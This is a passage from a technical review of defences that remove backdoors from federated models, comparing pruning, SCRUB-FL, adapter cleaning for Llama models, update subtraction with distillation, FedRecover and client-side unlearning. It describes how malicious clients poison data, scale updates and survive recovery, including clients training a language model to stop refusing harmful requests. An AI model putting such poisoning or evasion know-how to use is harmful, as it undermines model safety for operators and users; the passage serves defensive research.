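Wu and colleagues collect rankings instead of raw activations because a malicious client could report enormous activations and dominate their average. With rankings of 50 neurons from ten clients, one client can shift a neuron's average position by at most 49/10, or about five places. In a variant, the server sets a percentage and each client votes to delete that percentage of the neurons, choosing its least active ones. One client can then change each neuron's tally by only one vote.

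In the main tests on handwritten digits, ten clients each held images of only three digits. Wu and colleagues tried 18 backdoors, each making the model read one digit as another. All had an attack success rate (ASR) above 99% before the defence. Pruning alone brought the ASR below 10% in five cases with rankings and in seven with votes. In all the other cases it stayed above 97%. For a backdoor that turned 9 into 2, deleting 36 of the 50 neurons cut the ASR to 0.1%. For one that turned 9 into 5, deleting 39 neurons left the ASR at 99.9% and lowered clean accuracy from 98.4% to 95.7%.

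Wu and colleagues attribute the failures to neurons that both support the backdoor and help recognise ordinary digits. These neurons are active on clean images, so they are not pruned. The server has no triggered images and uses only clean accuracy to decide when to stop pruning, so it cannot tell whether the backdoor is gone.

Trimming extreme weights is meant to remove backdoor behavior that pruning misses. If more neurons support the correct answer than the attacker's, the model can give the attacker's answer only when some inputs or weights are unusually large. On a small network with 16 neurons in the last convolutional layer, trimming alone cut the ASR from over 99% to 3.2% on average, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. It did not help on the 50-neuron network. Wu and colleagues suggest that a backdoor there can spread over enough spare neurons to outnumber those supporting the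 correct answer, so it works with ordinary weights, which is why they prune first.

The table gives average results for the procedure with and without the extra training rounds. In the Fashion-MNIST experiments, one of the ten clients was an attacker. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, four of the ten clients carried out a distributed attack.

| Dataset | Measure (%) | No defence | Pruned and trimmed | Pruned, fine-tuned and trimmed |
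|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Clean accuracy | 98.3 | 94.4 | 96.9 |
| | ASR | 99.7 | 8.4 | 4.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clean accuracy | 88.1 | 82.5 | 86.4 |
| | ASR | 99.7 | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 72.4 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| | ASR | 87.6 | 13.0 | 32.7 |

Fine-tuning was worthwhile on the digits but not on CIFAR-10, where it raised clean accuracy by half a point and ASR by about 20 points. Malicious clients also take part in the fine-tuning rounds, and on CIFAR-10 they made up 40% of all clients. The server combines the new updates using its ordinary aggregation rule, so fine-tuning is exposed to the same attacks as the original federated training. Keeping removal fully separate from the aggregation rule requires skipping fine-tuning and accepting the lower accuracy.

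The aggregation rule can matter even without fine-tuning, because it shapes the model that the server cleans. The attackers in these tests scaled up their updates, which may be one reason the backdoors depended on extreme weights. A server that clips long updates might end up with a backdoor made of ordinary weights, which trimming would miss. Wu and colleagues tested only equal-weight FedAvg, so it is unknown how well their cleaning works with robust rules. They also considered attackers who falsify their rankings or avoid the neurons likely to be deleted, and report that these tactics made almost no difference. However, they give no figures, and the attackers were only 10% of the clients.

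In *SCRUB-FL*, Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) ran the original Fine-Pruning on federated models trained on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Pruning until the backdoor was gone reduced the average ASR from 99.1% to 9.8%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 96.2% to 42.4%. A server that stopped pruning at the first clear loss of accuracy would have kept a far more accurate model, probably with the backdoor still in it.

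### SCRUB-FL

Wehbi and colleagues designed SCRUB-FL to avoid this choice. It keeps every neuron and retrains the model not to react to the trigger. Only the attacker knows the trigger, so the clients build an approximation of it while training is still going on.

1. Each client trains its copy of the classifier as usual.
2. It then searches its own data for suspicious images, one class at a time, using two tests. Spectral signatures find the main direction in which the model's internal representations of a class vary, and flag the images that lie far along it. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups and flags the smaller one. The client keeps every image that either test flags.
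3. It trains a small generative adversarial network on the flagged images for 20 passes. This is a pair of networks in which a generator learns to produce images that the other network cannot distinguish from real ones.
4. It sends the generator to the server together with the classifier. The server combines the classifiers with ordinary data-weighted FedAvg and takes an equal-weight average of the generators.
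5. After the last round, the server draws 1,000 images from the averaged generator and uses them to make the classifier unlearn the backdoor.

Both tests rely on the network representing poisoned images similarly. These images carry the attacker's label because of the trigger, so their internal representations tend to resemble one another more than they resemble those of clean images in that class.

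For the unlearning step, let $G$ be the generated images, $V$ a set of clean labelled images, $C$ the number of classes and $u$ the target that gives each class a probability of $1/C$. With $H$ for cross-entropy, a measure of how badly predicted probabilities fit a target, the forgetting and preservation losses are

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x\in G} H(f_w(x),u), \qquad L_{\text{preserve}} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{(x,y)\in V} H(f_w(x),y),$$

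and the server minimises

$$L = 3\,L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{preserve}}.$$

The forgetting loss is lowest when the model gives every class the same probability, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. The preservation loss is the ordinary training loss on correctly labelled images. Wehbi and colleagues chose the weight of 3 by experiment, so that preservation would not outweigh forgetting. The server makes ten passes over the data.

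This objective trains the model to make uncertain predictions on suspicious images rather than to classify them correctly. A low attack success rate therefore does not show that the model can again recognise a stop sign that carries the trigger.

The experiments used 100 clients with non-IID data, 20 of which took part in each round. Each malicious client poisoned 30% of its training data. The figures below are averages over nine conditions, which combine malicious client shares of 20%, 30% and 40% with three kinds of attack. The attacks used one trigger, several triggers with different outputs, or several triggers that work only in combination. FLTrust is an aggregation rule that weights clients by comparing their updates with one computed on clean data at the server. Neural Cleanse is a removal method that reconstructs the smallest trigger it can find for each class, then trains the model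 to ignore it.

| Method | ASR, CIFAR-10 (%) | ASR, GTSRB (%) | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) | Clean accuracy, GTSRB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB-FL | 4.04 | 3.88 | 77.88 | 91.23 |
| Fine-Pruning | 8.67 | 9.78 | 72.65 | 42.43 |
| Neural Cleanse | 12.70 | 8.62 | 66.98 | 37.26 |
| FLAME | 67.94 | 47.22 | 56.96 | 65.21 |
| FLTrust | 68.43 | 54.78 | 65.16 | 70.87 |
| FedAvg, no defence | 98.39 | 99.08 | 81.67 | 96.18 |

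SCRUB-FL had the lowest ASR on both datasets and lowered clean accuracy by 3.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.0 on GTSRB. Its ASR stayed between 3.4% and 5.1% across the nine CIFAR-10 conditions. All three removal methods cut the ASR far more than FLAME and FLTrust did. Those two rules act on one round's updates at a time and cannot remove what got through in earlier rounds.

It is less clear how much of the result comes from the generated images. Wehbi and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 tests with one of the two detection methods switched off. In their table, the average ASR was 5.8% without spectral signatures and 5.3% without activation clustering, so a worse selection of suspicious images still led to a low ASR. Clean accuracy changed more, averaging 70.7% without spectral signatures. But every version kept a trained generator and the clean images. Comparisons with an untrained generator,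 or with the clean images alone, would show whether approximating the trigger is what lowers the ASR.

The averaged generator combines generators trained on very different images. Activation clustering always flags the smaller group in a class, even when none of the images are poisoned. Honest clients, at least 60% of the total, therefore contribute generators trained on genuine but unusual images. Teaching the classifier to be undecided about these images could harm clients with rare data, and average clean accuracy may not reveal the harm.

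### Does SCRUB-FL leave FedAvg unchanged?

Wehbi and colleagues describe SCRUB-FL as compatible with any existing federated learning system because the classifier step is identical to standard FedAvg. This is true of that step, and would also be true if the server used the median, but the rest of the system changes a good deal. Clients need new software and must train a second model in every round they join, and the server must receive, average and store that second model. An operator who first suspects a backdoor after training has finished has no generator to use and would have to go back to the clients to get one.

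The average of the generators is also unprotected, because the weakness that Blanchard and colleagues proved for plain averages applies to generators as much as to updates. Wehbi and colleagues exclude this problem by assuming that malicious clients poison their data but then follow the protocol, running the detection step honestly and training the generator as instructed. They argue that a client cannot see or influence which images the detection step flags, but that step runs on the client's own machine. An attacker who can scale up a classifier update before sending it, as in BackFed's single attack, could also send a generator that produces nothing useful. SCRUB-FL would then lose its approximation of the trigger, and the experiments do not show how much of the defence would remain.

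The server's clean data is a smaller problem. Wehbi and colleagues criticise other removal methods for needing clean data at the server, but their own preservation loss uses 500 labelled clean images taken from the test set. If the evaluation also included those images, they could have raised the reported CIFAR-10 accuracy by about one percentage point at most, since they are 5% of the test images. It matters more that they come from exactly the distribution on which the model is tested. A real server that collects its own 500 images may get a worse match to its clients' data, and preservation may work less well.

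SCRUB-FL can therefore run with FedAvg for the classifier, and there is good evidence that the combination works against attackers who only poison data. Its experiments do not cover other aggregation rules.

### Language models and averaged adapters

Federated fine-tuning of large language models usually leaves the original model frozen and trains a small add-on called an adapter. In the common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), each adapted weight matrix becomes

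$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $W_0$ is the frozen matrix, $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices that the client trains, $r$ is their shared inner dimension and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. (This $A$ is a matrix, not the aggregation rule.) Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, used LoRA with Llama 2 7B, where the adapter had 16.8 million parameters, about 0.25% of the model. The clients send only adapters, and the server averages them.

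Servers often average $B$ and $A$ separately, which generally gives a different result from averaging the weight changes $BA$. *FIRM* (2026) attributes this mismatch to earlier work on federated LoRA. Suppose each matrix is a single number, and one client sends $B=1$ and $A=1$ while another sends $B=-1$ and $A=-1$. Both clients have the same weight change, $BA=1$, but the averaged factors are both zero, so the combined adapter changes nothing.

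Post-hoc removal is easy to apply in this arrangement because the server ends with one adapter and one frozen model, whichever averaging rule it used. It can train the adapter further, prune it, or merge it into the model and clean the merged model. Removal is harder if several clients each compute an unlearning update and the server merges those updates. *FIRM* describes a failure in which the merged update grows too large and damages abilities the model should keep. In *Hierarchical Federated Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2025) train separate adapters for forgetting and retaining, then merge them in stages to reduce conflicts between the two goals, though they test the removal of unwanted knowledge, not backdoors.

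The closest federated test of cleaning an averaged adapter is in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024). Ten clients, three of them malicious, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for 100 rounds. The malicious clients trained on harmful requests paired with compliant answers so that the global model would stop refusing such requests. After the last round, the server trained the averaged adapter for 500 steps on 1,000 examples of safe and ordinary helpful answers written by another language model.

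Ye and colleagues applied this step after seven aggregation rules, and the table shows five of them. "Safe answers" is the share of answers that MD-Judge, an automatic classifier, rated safe. Helpfulness is the first-turn score on MT-Bench, a standard test.

| Rule | Safe answers, rule alone (%) | Safe answers after fine-tuning (%) | Helpfulness, rule alone | Helpfulness after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
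| FedAvg | 26.0 | 84.2 | 4.14 | 4.14 |
| Median | 23.9 | 86.4 | 3.88 | 4.06 |
| Trimmed mean | 26.4 | 84.0 | 4.20 | 3.95 |
| Krum | 27.9 | 82.3 | 4.16 | 3.88 |
| FoolsGold | 25.0 | 88.1 | 3.95 | 3.94 |

The robust rules made almost no difference, while fine-tuning raised the share of safe answers by 54 to 63 percentage points after every rule. Neither federated pruning nor SCRUB-FL has had such a proper test of effect compatibility across rules. Clean data can also be easier to get for language models, since a model can write it, but its quality matters a lot. After FedAvg, the share of safe answers rose to only 44.2% when the server used examples from an existing dataset, compared with 72.9% when the attacked model wrote its own examples.

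But the attack had no trigger, so the server knew which behaviour to correct and could write examples of it. The cleaned FedAvg model gave safe answers more often than an unattacked model (84.2% against 66.2%), which suggests that cleaning worked more by adding new safety training than by undoing the attack. If an attack used a hidden trigger, the server's examples would almost certainly not contain it, and the model could learn to answer all of them well while keeping the backdoor.

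Recent federated studies have focused on filtering adapters before averaging them. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) used similar attack data on the newer Llama 3.1 8B. In one setting with 30% malicious clients, between 11% and 21% of answers were safe under seven robust rules, including FLAME, compared with up to 77% under their own filter. They did not compare the filter with fine-tuning after training. For trigger backdoors, Chen and colleagues state that prevention during training is generally more effective than cleaning the model afterwards, but they test only prevention. In one of their attacks on Llama 2, the ASR was 92% under FedAvg, 84% under FLAME and zero under their filter.

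Testing a model too early can lead an operator to conclude that there is no backdoor to remove, even if the test uses the right trigger. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) studied 16 participants, one of them malicious, who exchanged adapters directly, without a server. The ASR of the worst-affected honest participant stayed close to normal for the first twelve rounds, then climbed to as much as 78%.

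### What removal achieves on language models trained in one place

Evidence on removing trigger backdoors from language models comes mainly from models trained in one place, and it suggests caution about simple fine-tuning. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, report that training a LoRA adapter on clean data is notably ineffective against a backdoor in the pretrained weights. They find that the adapter's changes are too weak relative to those weights and point in the wrong directions, overlapping with directions that respond to the trigger. This applies directly if the backdoor was already in the base model, or if the server merges the averaged adapter into the base model and then trains a new adapter to clean it. If the server instead keeps training the averaged adapter, as Ye and colleagues did, the backdoor is in the parameters being trained and may be easier to change.

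A different limitation of pruning is that it can remove useful parameters that the clients trained. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) prunes half of the LoRA parameters in one test and calculates that this affects only about 0.15% of the whole model. The frozen model's general abilities are therefore fairly safe, but the adapter contains everything the clients taught the model as well as the backdoor.

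A removal method can also fail because it targets the wrong part of the model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested two methods, one that corrects suspicious LoRA layers and one that prunes weights, against a backdoor in the embedding layer, which turns words into numbers, and neither removed it reliably. Clients who can send only LoRA weights for other layers cannot alter the embedding layer, so for a federated server that accepts only those weights, the risk lies mainly in the base model it starts from.

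Deliberately planting a second backdoor has given more promising results. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a two-step procedure in which the defender trains in a backdoor with a known trigger and a harmless response, then unlearns it. In 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original, unknown backdoors, and the second removed almost all of the rest. When the model contained up to four backdoors at once, the first step erased only about 36%, although unlearning one known backdoor still removed 52 of 60 others. A federated model could realistically contain several backdoors, because unrelated attackers can join the same training run.

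A federated version of this procedure would not need a list of malicious clients, which would help most when the poisoned data comes from honest clients. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* reports an ASR above 70% when all clients behaved honestly and only 2% of each client's data was poisoned. In that case, there are no malicious clients to filter out. This kind of poisoning might weaken some client-assisted removal methods and improve others. In federated pruning, neurons that respond to the trigger may look less dormant if most clients hold some triggered examples, so the clients' rankings could keep those neurons from being pruned. In SCRUB-FL, more clients would have triggered examples to train their generators on, which might improve the approximation of the trigger.

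## Removing a known attacker's contribution

A server may learn which clients planted a backdoor, for example when a detection method flags them after many rounds. Excluding them from future rounds does little to repair the model they have already altered. In *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), honest clients continued training a backdoored CIFAR-10 model without the attacker, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell only from 96.2% to 94.3%.

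Retraining from scratch without the attackers would work, but every remaining client would have to repeat all of its training. Federated unlearning aims for a similar model with less work. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues, 2026) traces the interest in it to privacy laws that let people demand the deletion of their data. Researchers therefore designed many of the methods for an honest client that wants to leave. They often test a method by putting a backdoor in that client's data, because the ASR then measures how much of the client's influence remains. A method that passes this test can still be useless against an attacker if it needs the departing client's help.

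### Subtraction under FedAvg

With equal-weight FedAvg and the same $n$ clients in every round, the final global model is the starting model plus all the averaged updates:

$$w_T = w_0 + \eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i^{(t)}.$$

Each client has its own terms in this sum. Wu, Zhu and Mitra (2022), in *Federated Unlearning with Knowledge Distillation*, remove the attacker $a$ by subtracting its terms:

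$$w' = w_T - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Delta_a^{(t)}.$$

They use $\eta=1$. For data-weighted FedAvg, the attacker's share of the data replaces $1/n$. The server only has to keep a running total of each client's updates. *FedTrident* (2026), a system for classifying road conditions, keeps such totals. According to its derivation, the divisor changes when the number of accepted clients varies, so an exact subtraction needs each round's update separately. A server could still keep just one total per client by dividing each update by the number of clients accepted that round before adding it.

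In the earlier example with five updates, FedAvg gave 2.06. Subtracting the attacker's 6.0/5 leaves 0.86, which is the sum of the four honest updates divided by five. Multiplying by 5/4 gives 1.075, the honest average. Wu, Zhu and Mitra decided against this rescaling because, over a whole training run, it would multiply every past change by $n/(n-1)$, even if the removed client had contributed almost nothing. They keep the original divisor, which is equivalent to replacing the attacker's updates with zeros.

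Subtracting the attacker's updates and rescaling is exact for one round but not for a whole run, because honest clients computed their later updates from a model the attacker had already changed. Suppose an honest client always moves a single weight halfway from its current value to 2. The weight starts at 0, and there are four honest clients and one malicious client. In the first round, the honest clients send 1 each and the malicious client sends 6, so FedAvg moves the weight to 2. In the second round, the weight is already at 2, so the honest clients send 0, and the malicious client also sends 0. Subtracting 6/5 from the final value of 2 leaves 0.8, or 1.0 after rescaling to average over four clients. Training without the malicious client would have reached 1.5. The missing 0.5 is the update the honest clients would have sent in the second round if the attacker had not moved the weight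 first.

In a real network these errors build up over many rounds and millions of weights. Wu, Zhu and Mitra call the total error the skew, and know of no way to calculate it without retraining. In their experiments, subtraction reduced the ASR to zero but cut clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80.8% to 10.0%, the same as random guessing among ten classes.

### Repair by distillation

The server repairs this damage with knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. The old, backdoored model is the teacher, and the model left after the subtraction is the student. The server runs unlabelled images through both and trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every class. These probabilities carry more information than a label would, such as that an image of a 7 looks a little like a 1 or a 9 and very little like a 3.

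To bring out these smaller probabilities, the server softens them with a temperature $\rho$. If $z_k$ is a model's raw score for class $k$, then

$$q_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/\rho)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\rho)}, \qquad L = \rho^2\sum_{x\in X} \mathrm{KL}\big(q^{\text{old}}(x)\,\|\,q^{\text{new}}(x)\big),$$

where $X$ is the set of images and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. As long as the images contain no triggers, the teacher's answers give the student no examples of the backdoor to copy.

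The table shows results from the 2024 paper. Ten clients with evenly mixed data took part in every round, and one of them was the attacker.

| Dataset | Measure (%) | Backdoored model | After subtraction | After distillation | Retrained without attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Clean accuracy | 98.9 | 93.6 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| | ASR | 98.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 84.1 | 32.9 | 84.8 | 84.3 |
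| | ASR | 96.2 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| GTSRB traffic signs | Clean accuracy | 99.7 | 11.2 | 99.2 | 99.6 |
| | ASR | 96.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| IMDB film reviews | Clean accuracy | 92.4 | 91.6 | 92.9 | 92.4 |
| | ASR | 100 | 5.6 | 7.5 | 8.9 |

The final models are about as good as retrained ones on both measures. The small ASR that remains on CIFAR-10 and IMDB comes from ordinary mistakes, since the retrained models have it too.

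Wu and colleagues argue that subtracting the attacker's updates guarantees complete removal of a backdoor, because only those updates can introduce one. This argument is not a proof, because the updates' effects on a network's behaviour do not simply add up the way their weights do. The CIFAR-10 and GTSRB results are also weak evidence for the claim, since subtraction destroyed most of the model's accuracy along with the backdoor. The results on digits and film reviews are better evidence, because subtraction removed nearly all of the backdoor while the model kept working.

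Distillation alone seems to remove much of the backdoor. In another experiment, they skipped subtraction and distilled the old model into one with random weights. On CIFAR-10 with the same network, the ASR was 1.7% and clean accuracy was 78.6%, compared with 84.8% for the full method. Across three networks on CIFAR-10, skipping subtraction lowered clean accuracy by 6 to 11 points, and on one of them it raised the ASR from 4.4% to 14.7%. Subtraction mainly gives the student a better starting point. Distillation alone uses no record of past updates, so a server could run it after any aggregation rule if the lower accuracy were acceptable.

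The distillation images came from the same source as the clients' data and were as numerous as the images in one client's dataset. A real server may only have images that match the clients' data less closely. On the handwritten digits, the cleaned model stayed free of the backdoor as long as fewer than 10% of the distillation images contained the trigger. The method also worked on non-IID digits, with an ASR below 0.2%.

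Wu and colleagues compared subtraction with federated pruning, which several of them had helped to develop. On CIFAR-10, subtraction cut the ASR by 94 percentage points and pruning cut it by 55. The comparison favours subtraction because the server was told who the attacker was, and pruning does not use that information.

The method also depends on a reasonably complete list of attackers. In one experiment, four malicious clients each planted one part of a trigger. The complete trigger still worked after the server removed one client's contribution and distilled the model. The server had to remove the contributions of at least two clients to disable the trigger.

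### Why subtraction depends on the rule

Unlike most robust rules, FedAvg is linear, meaning its output is a sum with a separate term for each client. The table shows the result of applying the same subtraction to the five updates under each rule. The third column gives the correct answer, the rule's output on the four honest updates alone. For Krum, this output is computed assuming that no attackers remain.

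| Rule | With the attacker | Without the attacker | After subtracting 6.0/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, equal weights | 2.06 | 1.075 | 0.86 |
| Median | 1.10 | 1.05 | −0.10 |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | 1.13 | 1.05 | −0.07 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| Norm clipping, $M=1.5$ | 1.16 | 1.075 | −0.04 |

Subtraction does the most harm when the robust rule has already limited the attacker's influence. The attacker moved the median only from 1.05 to 1.10, so subtracting 1.2 removes far more than the attacker added. It leaves the weight at −0.10, although every honest client's update would have raised it. Krum had ignored the malicious update, so the right amount to subtract was zero.

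Norm clipping is a partial exception because it still computes an average, so the server can subtract the attacker's share if it has stored each update as it was after clipping. That share is 1.5/5 = 0.3, and subtracting it from the average of 1.16 leaves 0.86, as with FedAvg.

For the median, the server could store each client's update from every round, instead of one total per client, and recompute each round without the attacker. However, the honest updates from later rounds would still come from the altered model. Distillation might repair the model even after a poor subtraction, since it can train a model from random weights, but the subtraction would then have contributed nothing. Both papers tested the method only with FedAvg.

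### FedRecover

FedRecover avoids this problem by replaying the training run without the attackers, under the original aggregation rule. It needs every client's past updates and the stored global model from each round. Feeding the honest clients' old updates back into the rule unchanged does not work, because those updates were computed from different global models. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried this on handwritten digits in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* and got error rates of 85% to 90%, close to guessing.

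Cao and colleagues instead adjust each old update to the new model. They treat an update as a gradient $g$, which the server subtracts from the weights. If $\bar w_t$ and $\bar g_i^{(t)}$ are the stored model and update, and $\hat w_t$ is the model in the replay, the estimated update is

$$\hat g_i^{(t)} = \bar g_i^{(t)} + H_i^{(t)}(\hat w_t-\bar w_t).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. For a single weight, it is the slope of the gradient. Suppose a client sent a gradient of 4 when the weight was 3, and the replay has reached a weight of 2. If the gradient increases by 2 for each unit of weight, the estimated gradient is 4 + 2 × (2 − 3) = 2.

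For a network the full Hessian would be far too large to store. The server uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, to approximate the product $H(\hat w_t-\bar w_t)$ from a few recent rounds in which it had exact updates. It therefore has to ask the clients for some exact updates along the way:

1. The server drops the detected clients and goes back to the initial global model.
2. During warm-up, the first 20 rounds, the remaining clients compute exact updates.
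3. After that the server estimates the updates itself, with a periodic correction every tenth round in which the clients compute them exactly.
4. If any coordinate of an estimate is unusually large compared with the stored updates, the server asks that client for an exact update.
5. The clients compute exact updates again in the last five rounds.

In a run of 2,000 rounds, this requires 20 + 197 + 5 = 222 exact rounds, not counting any requests in step 4. This saves the clients about 89% of the work of retraining.

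The table gives results on handwritten digits after a backdoor attack by 20 of 100 clients. The middle columns show a version that trains only in the exact rounds and makes no estimates.

| Rule | Clean accuracy, no estimates (%) | ASR, no estimates (%) | Clean accuracy, FedRecover (%) | ASR, FedRecover (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 48 | 18 | 94 | 0 |
| Median | 32 | 8 | 90 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | 39 | 15 | 91 | 1 |

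The estimates clearly help the model learn its main task. The low ASRs for the median and the trimmed mean are weak evidence that recovery removes the backdoor, because both rules held the ASR to 1% without any recovery when Wang and colleagues ran a backdoor attack under nearly the same conditions.

A test with 40 malicious clients is more informative. The trimmed mean failed against that many, and the attack success rate reached 100%. FedRecover reduced the rate to 1% with a clean accuracy of 93%, the same as retraining, and saved the clients 88% of the work on average.

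FedRecover's saving looks smaller against other baselines. Cao and colleagues had each client train on a single small batch per round, whereas clients in federated systems usually train for longer between rounds to reduce communication. They found that retraining with 50 batches per round needed 35% less communication than FedRecover, though it took more than 30 times as much computation. FedRecover's estimates are also based on treating an update as a gradient at the current global model, which is not exact when a client takes several steps before reporting.

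The clients' savings require more storage on the server. Cao and colleagues estimate about 100 terabytes for a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds with ResNet-20, a small image network, and they consider this acceptable for a data centre. Larger models need more storage. A LoRA adapter with 16.8 million parameters, the size used with Llama 2 7B in the previous section, takes about 67 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, so 100 clients over 100 rounds would need roughly 670 gigabytes.

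### A general claim and a narrow theorem

The claim that FedRecover is independent of the aggregation rule holds for its interface, because the replay calls whatever rule the server used before. The theorem that Cao and colleagues prove covers much less. Let $w^*_t$ be the model from retraining and $\hat w_t$ the one from FedRecover. Then

$$\lVert \hat w_t-w^*_t\rVert \le q^t\,\lVert \hat w_0-w^*_0\rVert+\frac{1-q^t}{1-q}\,\eta M, \qquad q=\sqrt{1-\eta\mu}.$$

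The first term is zero if both runs start from the same model. The second is the accumulated effect of estimation errors, where $M$ is the largest error in any one estimate. Because $q$ is less than one, old errors fade and the total stays bounded. If the estimates are perfect, the two runs end at the same model.

The proof assumes that the server uses FedAvg and has detected every malicious client, and that step 4 is switched off. It also assumes that each client's loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point; $\mu$ measures how steeply the bowl curves. Neural networks do not have such losses, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. The proof relies on FedAvg because an average of estimates cannot be further off than the worst of them, and because averaging preserves the pull of each client's loss towards its lowest point. A proof for the median would need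 a different argument for the second point.

The evidence for using FedRecover with other rules therefore comes from experiments with the median and the trimmed mean. Cao and colleagues left out Krum because they considered it neither accurate nor robust, so the earlier question about Krum's sudden switches between clients remains open.

### When detection misses someone

Detection is rarely perfect. During the replay, a missed attacker can attack again whenever the server asks for exact updates, and in the rounds between, the server uses the malicious updates it stored from that attacker to compute its estimates.

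Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover when detection missed up to half of the malicious clients or wrongly removed up to half of the honest ones. The attack in these tests lowered overall accuracy rather than planting a backdoor. FedRecover's error stayed close to that of retraining, except with FedAvg when detection missed 40% or more of the attackers. But the missed attackers also took part in the retraining, so a similar error does not mean the recovered model was clean.

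In a separate backdoor test, the malicious clients that had been missed adapted their attack to the recovery. The attack success rate stayed low, and clean accuracy fell slightly. The server was using the trimmed mean, which can limit the influence of a few remaining attackers by itself. FedAvg has no such protection, so an incomplete list of attackers can do more harm when the server replays training with it.

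Wang and colleagues later designed an attack on the recovery phase and found that malicious clients who remain in that phase can keep the recovered model poisoned. In their experiments on handwritten digits, 20% of the 80 clients taking part in the recovery were malicious. Their method, UnlearnGuard, withstood the attack. It follows the same plan as FedRecover but checks every estimated update against the client's recent updates. In one version, the server accepts an estimate only if it is no further from the client's last few stored updates than those updates are from each other. Otherwise, the server asks the client for an exact update. The guarantee for UnlearnGuard again assumes that detection has found every malicious client, so it does not cover recovery with malicious clients still taking part, which is the case the method was built for.

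### A recent comparison

In *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on handwritten digits under FedAvg, after a backdoor attack by 6 of 20 clients. FedEraser retrains for the same number of rounds, using the stored updates to set the size of each step and new training to set its direction. Crab speeds this up by selecting which rounds and clients to use. Their own method, FAUN, starts from the backdoored model.

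| Method | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRecover | 0.5 | 90.4 | 744 |
| FedEraser | 1.1 | 91.8 | 490 |
| Crab | 0.8 | 93.7 | 338 |
| FAUN | 0.5 | 97.3 | 124 |
| Retraining | 0.3 | 97.8 | 406 |

All of the methods removed the backdoor, but FedRecover took longer than retraining and produced a less accurate model. Its estimates reduce the clients' computing time but add to the server's, and the total running time includes both. Clients in this test made five passes over their data per round, so their updates were not simple gradients, which may be one reason for the lower accuracy.

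FAUN keeps only the last ten updates from each malicious client and averages them. It uses a small clean dataset to adjust this average towards the direction that would do the most damage, then subtracts the result from the model during the first ten rounds of further training by the honest clients. In total it ran for 50 rounds instead of 200. (The printed formula gives these updates the same sign as ordinary training gradients, which would repeat the malicious step, but the text makes clear that the aim is to cancel it.) FAUN does not try to calculate the attacker's exact share, so it does not rely on linearity the way plain subtraction does. However, the comparison covers only FedAvg, and after a robust rule the recent malicious updates may poorly reflect what reached the model.

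### Unlearning at the client

A client can also erase its own influence. Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Unlearning*, have the departing client reverse its training, changing the model so that its loss on its own data goes up. Without a limit this would soon destroy the model, because the loss can grow for ever. The client therefore solves

$$\max_w F_a(w) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert w-w_{\text{ref}}\rVert\le\delta, \qquad w_{\text{ref}}=\frac{n\,w_T-W_a}{n-1},$$

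where $F_a$ is its loss and $W_a$ its last local model. Whenever a step leaves the permitted region, the client moves back to the nearest point inside it, a technique called projected gradient ascent. The server then adopts the result as the global model, and the remaining clients train it for a few rounds. Nobody has to store past updates.

The reference model $w_{\text{ref}}$ is meant to be the average of the other clients' models, but the formula for it assumes equal-weight FedAvg. If the weight in the five-update example starts at 0, the formula gives (5 × 2.06 − 6.0)/4 = 1.075 under FedAvg, which is the honest average. If the server uses the median instead, the formula gives (5 × 1.10 − 6.0)/4 = −0.125, so the client would search for a solution in the wrong place.

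In a test with five clients and handwritten digits, one round of further training after the reversal brought clean accuracy to 95.3% and the ASR to 11.4%. Retraining needed more than five rounds to reach a similar result. Across three datasets, Halimi and colleagues reduced communication by a factor of up to 24.

An attacker has no reason to cooperate with this method. It could refuse or send back a model of its choice, which the server would adopt without averaging it with other models. The method suits an honest client that discovers poisoned examples in its own data, such as a hospital whose records someone has tampered with.

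FedCARE, a newer method of this kind, does not need the reference model. In *FedCARE* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026), the server first trains a generator to produce artificial images that the global model recognises as members of each class. The departing client starts from the global model and compares two directions. One, $g_{\text{tar}}$, increases the loss on the data it wants to forget, and the other, $g_{\text{ref}}$, increases the loss on the artificial images. If they partly agree, it removes the part they share:

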